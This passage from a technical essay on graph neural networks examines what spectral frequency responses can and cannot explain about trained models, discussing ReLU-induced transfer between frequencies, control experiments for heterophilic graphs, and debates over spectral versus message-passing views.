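| Perceptron, original features | 74.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 |
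| Perceptron, with eigenvectors | 86.6 | 77.3 | 91.4 |
| GCN | 86.6 | 79.3 | 90.2 |

On Pubmed, a perceptron that ignores the edges is almost as accurate as the GCN. Each paper's own features evidently contain most of the useful information, and a filter that keeps only low frequencies mixes them with the features of other papers. The higher frequencies that the GCN needs were already in the input, so this exception is also no evidence that creating new frequencies helps.

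### Heterophilic graphs

All three of these graphs are homophilic. On heterophilic graphs, a linear model can amplify whatever high frequencies the features already contain, as JacobiConv's results on Chameleon and Squirrel show, so creating new ones may not be more useful there.

The formula of Ayday and colleagues for the error of linear GNNs indicates when a weakened frequency does real damage. For each frequency, it simplifies to

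error = (ca² + c²t) / (a + c)²

Here t is the energy of the target, a is the energy of the features after filtering, and c is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of labelled nodes. The first term comes from fitting noise and the second from failing to fit part of the target.

Suppose the labels alternate on a ring, the features contain the same signal, and t and the noise variance are both 1. Without filtering, a is 1, and one GCN step reduces it to 1/9. As a percentage of the target's energy, the errors are:

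| Labelled nodes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| One GCN step | 25 | 1.5 | 0.11 |

A low-pass filter does a lot of harm when there are few labels but almost none when there are many. If the features lack the frequency, a is zero and the error equals t, however many labels there are. Judging whether a linear model will do well therefore requires knowing the energy at a frequency and the number of labels, as well as whether the frequency is present, which Wang and Zhang checked.

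The formula assumes that each eigenvector of the Laplacian appears in its own direction of feature space. Real features satisfy this only approximately, but Ayday and colleagues report the same trends in their experiments with non-linear GNNs.

Published accuracies on heterophilic graphs vary for reasons that have little to do with non-linearity. On Squirrel, Wang and Zhang measured 57.4% for JacobiConv, while Lin and colleagues measured 33.7%. This gap is five times as large as the lead of Lin and colleagues' non-linear filters over JacobiConv. A different split of the data probably explains most of it, since Wang and Zhang trained on 60% of the nodes. Ayday and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simple architectures can outperform more sophisticated ones in a fair comparison. Roth and Liebig's gains on heterophilic datasets in 2025 came from a layer with more flexible aggregation, so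 they don't show the effect of ReLU on its own.

### Predictions about whole graphs

The case for non-linearity between aggregation steps is stronger when a network makes one prediction for an entire graph. Such networks often add up the outputs of all nodes. Suppose a feature on the ring is 1 at four nodes and 0 at the other four. The 1s may be next to each other or alternate with the 0s.

A linear GCN that sums its outputs cannot distinguish these two arrangements. If all nodes have the same degree, aggregation leaves each channel's sum unchanged, so the result depends only on the number of marked nodes. A perceptron after the sum doesn't help, because it receives the same input in both cases.

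A ReLU before the sum solves the problem. If we subtract 0.5 from every value after one GCN step and apply ReLU, the outputs add up to 4/3 when the marked nodes are adjacent and 2/3 when they alternate. On a regular graph, the sum depends only on frequency 0. ReLU, unlike a linear filter, can move information there from other frequencies.

Wu and colleagues found weaknesses in SGC on such tasks. When they replaced the GCN inside a larger graph classifier with SGC, it reached 71.0% on the chemical compounds of NCI1 and 76.2% on the collaboration networks of COLLAB, far behind GIN. On QM8, a dataset of molecules' quantum properties, SGC's mean error was 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the more advanced models LNet and AdaLNet.

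These gaps do not isolate the effect of non-linearity, since GIN, LNet and AdaLNet also aggregate differently. The classifier did no better with a GCN than with SGC, perhaps because it had other non-linear parts.

The Austen task also required one prediction for each signal, but all passages share the same 189 words, so the output layer could give each word its own weight. Molecules differ in size and have no fixed order of atoms. Networks for molecules therefore usually rely on sums or averages, which makes it useful to move information to frequency 0.

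## What a frequency response can explain about a trained network

Researchers often explain a GNN's accuracy by the frequency response of its filter. This response fully describes a linear filter, but a network with ReLU generally has no single frequency response, because ReLU mixes frequencies.

### A linear map that depends on the input

ReLU multiplies positive numbers by 1 and all others by 0. *Training Matters* (2020) uses this fact to write ReLU as a matrix. If z is one channel after aggregation and mixing, then

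ReLU(z) = Mz

The diagonal matrix M has a 1 at every node where z is positive (an active node) and a 0 at every other node. M depends on the input, but for any given input the layer is a linear map. Nearby inputs share the same map as long as z does not change sign at any node.

In the basis of Laplacian eigenvectors, the mask becomes UᵀMU, with the entries

(UᵀMU)_ij = Σ u_i(v) u_j(v), summed over the active nodes v

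Each entry is how much the mask transfers from eigenvector j to eigenvector i. If all nodes are active, the sum is zero for any two different eigenvectors because they are perpendicular. If only some are active, the remaining terms generally don't cancel.

On a connected graph, the mask M keeps all frequencies separate only if it is the same at every node of the channel. Frequency 0 is enough to prove this. Its only eigenvector, u₀, has entries proportional to the square roots of the node degrees, so none of them is zero. If the mask transfers nothing out of frequency 0, Mu₀ must be a multiple of u₀. M multiplies each entry of u₀ by 0 or 1, so it must multiply them all by the same number. The nodes are therefore either all active or all inactive.

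Let a_j be the share of eigenvector u_j's energy that lies at active nodes. The mask reduces the squared length of u_j from 1 to a_j, and the component still along u_j has squared length a_j². A share a_j of the remaining energy therefore stays with u_j, and the other 1 − a_j moves to other eigenvectors. If several eigenvectors have the same frequency, only energy that reaches a different frequency counts as transfer between frequencies.

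For a network with K layers, one channel and weights of 1, the map at a given input is

J = M_K S … M₂ S M₁ S

With more channels, there is one such matrix for each pair of input and output channels, and biases add a separate signal. The off-diagonal entries of UᵀJU measure the transfer between frequencies in the whole network. *Bridging the Gap Between Spectral and Spatial Domains in Graph Neural Networks* (Balcilar et al., 2020) calls UᵀSU the full frequency profile of an aggregation matrix S, and its diagonal the standard profile. The same distinction applies to J, except that J changes with the input.

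*Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) describes each layer of a spectral GNN as an element-wise update of the frequencies. This description is exact for the filter, but it fails for a ReLU applied to node values whenever only some nodes are active.

Attention adds a further complication because S also depends on the input. Small changes to the input alter the attention weights, so the matrix that reproduces the output at one input no longer describes how the output responds to those changes. Ayday and colleagues acknowledge that GAT is not defined in the spectral domain and treat it as having a learnable frequency response.

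### One layer on the ring

In this example, a single GCN layer has one channel and a weight of 1. The input is the slow cosine shifted by half a node, and all its energy is at frequency 0.293. Aggregation multiplies the input by 0.805, and ReLU then keeps only the four positive values, at nodes 6, 7, 0 and 1.

This mask is symmetric about the midpoint between nodes 7 and 0, as are the input, the constant signal and suitably placed waves with two and three cycles. Symmetric signals remain symmetric, so these four are enough to describe the output. The layer transfers the following amounts between them:

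| To frequency | From 0 | From 0.293 | From 1 | From 1.707 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.372 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 0.293 | 0.462 | 0.402 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.167 | −0.064 |
| 1.707 | −0.191 | 0 | 0.154 | −0.069 |

Only the second column matters for this input. Squaring its entries shows that half of the output energy stays at frequency 0.293, while 42.7% moves to frequency 0 and 7.3% to frequency 1.

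The diagonal does not show this, and a plot of it would look like an ordinary GCN filter at half strength. Its entries are exactly half of the GCN's usual factors of 1, 0.805, 0.333 and −0.138, because each of the four waves has half of its energy at active nodes.

Adding a constant between −0.3 and 0.3 to the input leaves the mask and the table unchanged. Adding 1 makes every value positive after aggregation, so all nodes become active and the off-diagonal entries vanish. The layer then has the GCN's frequency response, although its weights have not changed.

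### Dividing the output by the input

Bianchi, Grattarola and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks with Convolutional ARMA Filters*, use a simpler measure. They note that non-linear functions rule out the theoretical response of their network, so they compute an empirical one. For each eigenvector u_i, they divide the average output coefficient by the average input coefficient:

h̃_i = (mean of u_iᵀy over the output channels) / (mean of u_iᵀx over the input channels)

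For a linear filter with one channel, the ratio of output to input at each frequency is the frequency response. With ReLU, some of the output at a frequency can come from input at other frequencies, so treating the ratio as a frequency response attributes that output to the wrong input.

In the ring example, the ratio is 0.402 at frequency 0.293. At frequency 0 it is undefined, because the output has energy there but the input has none. Adding a constant of 0.01 to the input makes the ratio at frequency 0 26.8, and subtracting 0.01 makes it −25.8. These values are large because almost all the output at frequency 0 comes from the slow wave, and the ratio divides that output by the input's tiny component at frequency 0. The corresponding diagonal entry of the table is 0.5 in both cases.

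Averaging over channels causes another problem, even in linear networks. In the earlier two-channel example, the channels were low + high and low − high. The high components cancel in the average, so the ratio at frequency 2 is undefined, although both channels contain the alternating signal.

Bianchi and colleagues checked their measure on the graph and features of Cora. Their layer approximates an ARMA filter, whose response is a ratio of polynomials, by repeatedly aggregating the features and mixing the original ones back in. As they increased the repetitions from one to three, the empirical response approached the theoretical one. They took this as support for using the measure on networks whose response is unknown.

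But ReLU probably had no effect in the check. Cora's word features and the aggregation matrix contain no negative numbers, and the weights in the check were positive, so ReLU had no negative values to remove unless the features were centred first. The agreement shows that the ratio works for a linear filter, but not that it works when ReLU transfers energy between frequencies.

### Whether a low-pass filter explains failure under heterophily

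GCNs are often said to fail on heterophilic graphs because they are low-pass filters. *Generalized Linear Graph Representation* (2026) argues similarly that smoothing filters often suit homophilic graphs and sharpening filters often suit heterophilic ones. It also notes that each layer of its model learns its own response and that these responses may differ between runs. The curve from one layer is therefore not the response of the whole network.

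The GCN's filter shows how much one aggregation step weakens each frequency in the features. The explanation also assumes that the labels depend on the weakened frequencies and that the rest of the network cannot make up for the loss. Three controls can test these assumptions:

| Control | Result that supports the explanation | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| No graph: replace S with the identity | The perceptron beats the GCN | The perceptron does no better |
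| No non-linearity: keep the filter, remove ReLU | The linear network does about as badly | The GCN does much better than the linear network |
| Another filter: keep the rest of the network | A high-pass filter raises accuracy | Accuracy stays the same or falls |

The perceptron is the natural first baseline, because a GCN can perform poorly on a heterophilic graph and still benefit from aggregation, as it did on Chameleon with the original labels.

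However, the perceptron must not receive features computed from the graph. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Telegram, a directed graph. A perceptron reached 38.0% accuracy with the original features and 89.4% with only each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. The second perceptron used information about the graph even though it performed no aggregation.

For the filter swap, a good pair of aggregation matrices is

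(I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2))/2 and (I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2))/2

The two filters have responses 1 − λ/2 and λ/2, which are mirror images. Both use the same edges and need the same number of weights. Replacing a GCN with a model such as FAGCN would be a less direct test, because FAGCN also learns a coefficient for every edge.

Swapping in a high-pass filter also changes which nodes are active, because different values reach ReLU. Testing the swap with and without ReLU would separate the two effects. If the high-pass filter helps equally in both cases, the filter explains the gain, but if it helps only with ReLU, the gain depends on how the filter interacts with the mask of active nodes.

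Some differences between aggregation matrices don't appear in a response curve. Jiang and colleagues also trained a message-passing network on Telegram with every feature set to 1. Accuracy was 93.0% with symmetric normalisation, as in a GCN, but 38.0% with row normalisation, which averages over neighbours. Averaging equal features gives equal features, so the row-normalised network could not learn anything about the nodes' degrees.

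On an undirected graph, the two normalised matrices have the same eigenvalues, so plots of their factors would be identical. But their eigenvectors differ, and only row normalisation leaves a constant signal unchanged. Telegram's edges are directed, so this comparison of eigenvalues doesn't apply to it exactly.

### Whether a flexible filter explains success

A model's success can also come from its filter's ability to take many shapes. *Benchmarking Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (2024), for example, links the success of spectral GNNs on both homophilic and heterophilic graphs to their diverse and adaptive filters.

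A learned response shows which filter training found, but not whether the network needed it. To find out, one has to put a simpler filter into the same network and train it again. Bianchi and colleagues did this for four types of layer, keeping the number of hidden units, the data splits and the training procedure the same. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Layer | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | PPI |
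|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Chebyshev | 79.5 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 86.4 |
| CayleyNet | 81.2 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 84.9 |
| ARMA | 83.4 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 90.5 |

The GCN has the least flexible filter of the four, yet it did best on Pubmed and beat the Chebyshev layer on Cora. It did worst on PPI, a collection of protein networks. Bianchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data. The citation networks had only 20 labelled papers per class, so a simple filter was less likely to overfit, whereas PPI had enough labels to train more complex filters.

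These results show that more flexibility doesn't always help, but they don't prove that flexibility caused the gains on PPI. A Chebyshev layer has a separate weight matrix for each polynomial. The ARMA layer adds skip connections and averages several parallel stacks, each with its own ReLUs. Either model could have gained from these features.

A stricter test would replace the trained model's learned response with the closest straight line and retrain the remaining weights. If accuracy barely changed, the extra flexibility was unnecessary. An easier check is to train the model several times. If the learned curves differ widely between runs but the accuracy does not, their exact shape cannot matter much.

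Another useful test is to remove the non-linear functions but keep the flexible filter. JacobiConv does well without these functions, which supports the filter explanation for that model, although part of its success comes from polynomials that are easier to train.

### Testing whether the transfers help

*Nonlinear Maps Between Irreducible Representations in Graph Neural Networks* (Shayestehfar, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 that tests whether tracking the transfers between frequencies can improve predictions. The experiment assigns a signal to all triples of nodes in a graph. These triples are the nodes of a second graph, called a Johnson graph, which links any two triples that share two nodes. If the original graph has at least six nodes, the Johnson graph has only four distinct frequencies. They correspond roughly to global variation, variation due to single nodes, variation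 due to pairs, and variation specific to triples.

A linear map that doesn't depend on how the original nodes are numbered can only rescale these four components, while ReLU can transfer energy between them. A constant input gives a constant output, but for the graph sizes in the experiment, an input in any of the other three components can produce output in all four.

Shayestehfar's model, Specht Triple, separates the four components, applies ReLU to each one, and then records how much of the result is at each frequency. The main control has the same four components and can rescale them and mix their channels freely, but it sums them before applying a single ReLU. Each model adds a correction with 884 trained parameters to the prediction of the same frozen GIN.

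The task was to predict two properties of artificial graphs with 15 to 24 nodes. One was the diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes, and the other was the second-smallest eigenvalue of D − A. The mean squared errors over ten runs were:

| Model | Diameter | Eigenvalue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN alone | 0.117 | 0.065 | 0.091 |
| Control with one ReLU | 0.101 | 0.038 | 0.069 |
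| Specht Triple | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.062 |

Specht Triple reduced the average error by 11% compared with the control, with a 95% interval of 2% to 18%, and did better in seven of the ten runs. Most of the gain came from the diameter.

The control also has a ReLU, so it too transfers energy between frequencies. The experiment therefore tests whether organising the computation around these transfers helps, not whether the transfers themselves are useful. Shayestehfar cautions that the experiment compares complete designs, which differ in several ways. A version with four separate ReLUs but one combined summary would show whether recording each transfer separately matters.

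### Whether "frequency" is the right word

All these tests assume that graph frequencies are a useful description. Guo and colleagues argue that spectral GNNs depend less on the graph Fourier basis than their designers believed. One reason is that Laplacian eigenvectors often don't behave like waves. On a three-dimensional mesh of a horse, Guo and colleagues found that many eigenvectors did not oscillate across the whole shape.

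For example, suppose two nodes share their only neighbour. The signal with values 1 and −1 on these two nodes and 0 everywhere else is an eigenvector with frequency 1, and it is confined to the two nodes however large the graph is.

Guo and colleagues also argue that practical filters are too simple to single out individual eigenvectors. A typical polynomial has far fewer coefficients than a large graph has frequencies. Guo and colleagues consider this limit fundamental, because more complex filters would be less stable and generalise worse. Simple filters also hide the problems with the eigenvectors, because the network never uses eigenvectors one at a time.

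The argument is weakest against frequency responses, because a simple filter multiplies each eigenvector by an exact factor whether or not the eigenvector resembles a wave.

Jiang and colleagues go further and call for an end to research on spectral GNNs for node classification. They credit the models' success to message passing, in which every node repeatedly combines its features with those of its neighbours. A filter that is a polynomial of degree k in the Laplacian combines each node's features only with those of nodes up to k steps away, so a spectral GNN with such a filter is a message-passing network.

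This equivalence is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer either description, because if two formulas define the same computation, no experiment can show that one rather than the other explains the results. Jiang and colleagues also see a contradiction, because nearby neighbours help more than distant ones, yet a polynomial needs all its terms to match an arbitrary response. But low-degree polynomials may predict new labels better even if they can't match every response exactly.

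They also claim that the GCN is not a first-order Chebyshev filter. In ChebNet, such a filter has the form w₀x + w₁(L − I)x. Setting w₀ = 1 and w₁ = −1 gives (2I − L)x, which is the GCN before Kipf and Welling changed the self-loops. Bianchi and colleagues derive the GCN in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues' more specific evidence comes from two models for directed graphs. One of them, MagNet, subtracts an identity matrix from the Laplacian, which they report as a coding error. The subtraction is the standard correction for using Chebyshev polynomials, which are designed for values between −1 and 1, on graph frequencies, which lie between 0 and 2. Bianchi and colleagues give this correction as 2L/λ_max − I, which equals L − I when λ_max is 2.

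A bug here would make little difference, because MagNet uses only the first two polynomials, and the learned weights can turn any combination of x and Lx into a combination of x and (L − I)x. Jiang and colleagues are right that such a layer reaches only immediate neighbours and closely resembles GraphSAGE, but this is due to the low polynomial degree, not a bug.

Their case against HoloNet is stronger. They report that one of its modules should aggregate over several steps but repeats the first step with different coefficients:

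AᵀXW₀ + ½AᵀXW₁ + ¼AᵀXW₂ + …

The sum equals AᵀXW for a single matrix W, so the extra terms can affect training but not what the layer can represent. HoloNet's published results on Chameleon and Squirrel relied on this module. If the report is accurate, a flexible multi-step filter cannot explain those results, because the code never computed one. But faults in one or two directed models are poor evidence about spectral GNNs as a whole.

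Vasileiou and colleagues suggest reconciling the two views by describing spectral and message-passing GNNs as overlapping families that start from different symmetries. The output must not depend on the order in which a node's neighbours are listed in message passing, or on the choice of eigenvectors in a spectral GNN, such as the arbitrary cosine and sine on the ring.

Despite their different origins, spectral and message-passing GNNs can provably distinguish the same graphs under mild conditions. They can also approximate the same functions if the eigenvalues of the graph matrix stay within fixed limits, as they do for the normalised Laplacian. With an unnormalised adjacency matrix, the largest eigenvalue can grow with the size of the graph, and message-passing GNNs then cannot approximate some spectral GNNs.

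Vasileiou and colleagues choose between the message-passing and spectral views depending on the question. Message passing suits questions about discrete structure, directed edges and efficient computation on very large graphs, while the spectral view suits questions about smoothing, bottlenecks and communities.

Frequencies are less useful for describing where a signal travels. On the ring, a single spike at node 0 has the same energy at each frequency as a spike at node 4. A filter with the factors 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 at the five frequencies moves the spike from one node to the other, but it would appear to do nothing in a plot of the factors' magnitudes.

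In *Beyond Oversquashing*, Nagar, Lin and Levie (2026) measure a signal's location directly. They choose a node feature as a coordinate, average it using the signal's energy as weights, and measure how widely the energy spreads around this average. They conclude that standard spectral GNNs leave a signal's location unchanged and only spread it out. The ring example shows that this cannot hold for every graph filter, but their measure detects movement that the energy distribution does not show.

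The weakest point in Vasileiou and colleagues' position is that their equivalence covers what networks can compute, not what they learn in training. Two families with the same expressive power can still learn different functions from the same data. Their case for the spectral view of smoothing also relies largely on frequency responses, which describe a network only between its non-linear functions. They propose benchmarks that control the graph matrix and test smoothing, bottlenecks and communities separately. They also want researchers to control for positional encodings, extra features that give a network each node's position in the graph. In their view, these encodings account for a substantial part of the gains that researchers have credited to new architectures.
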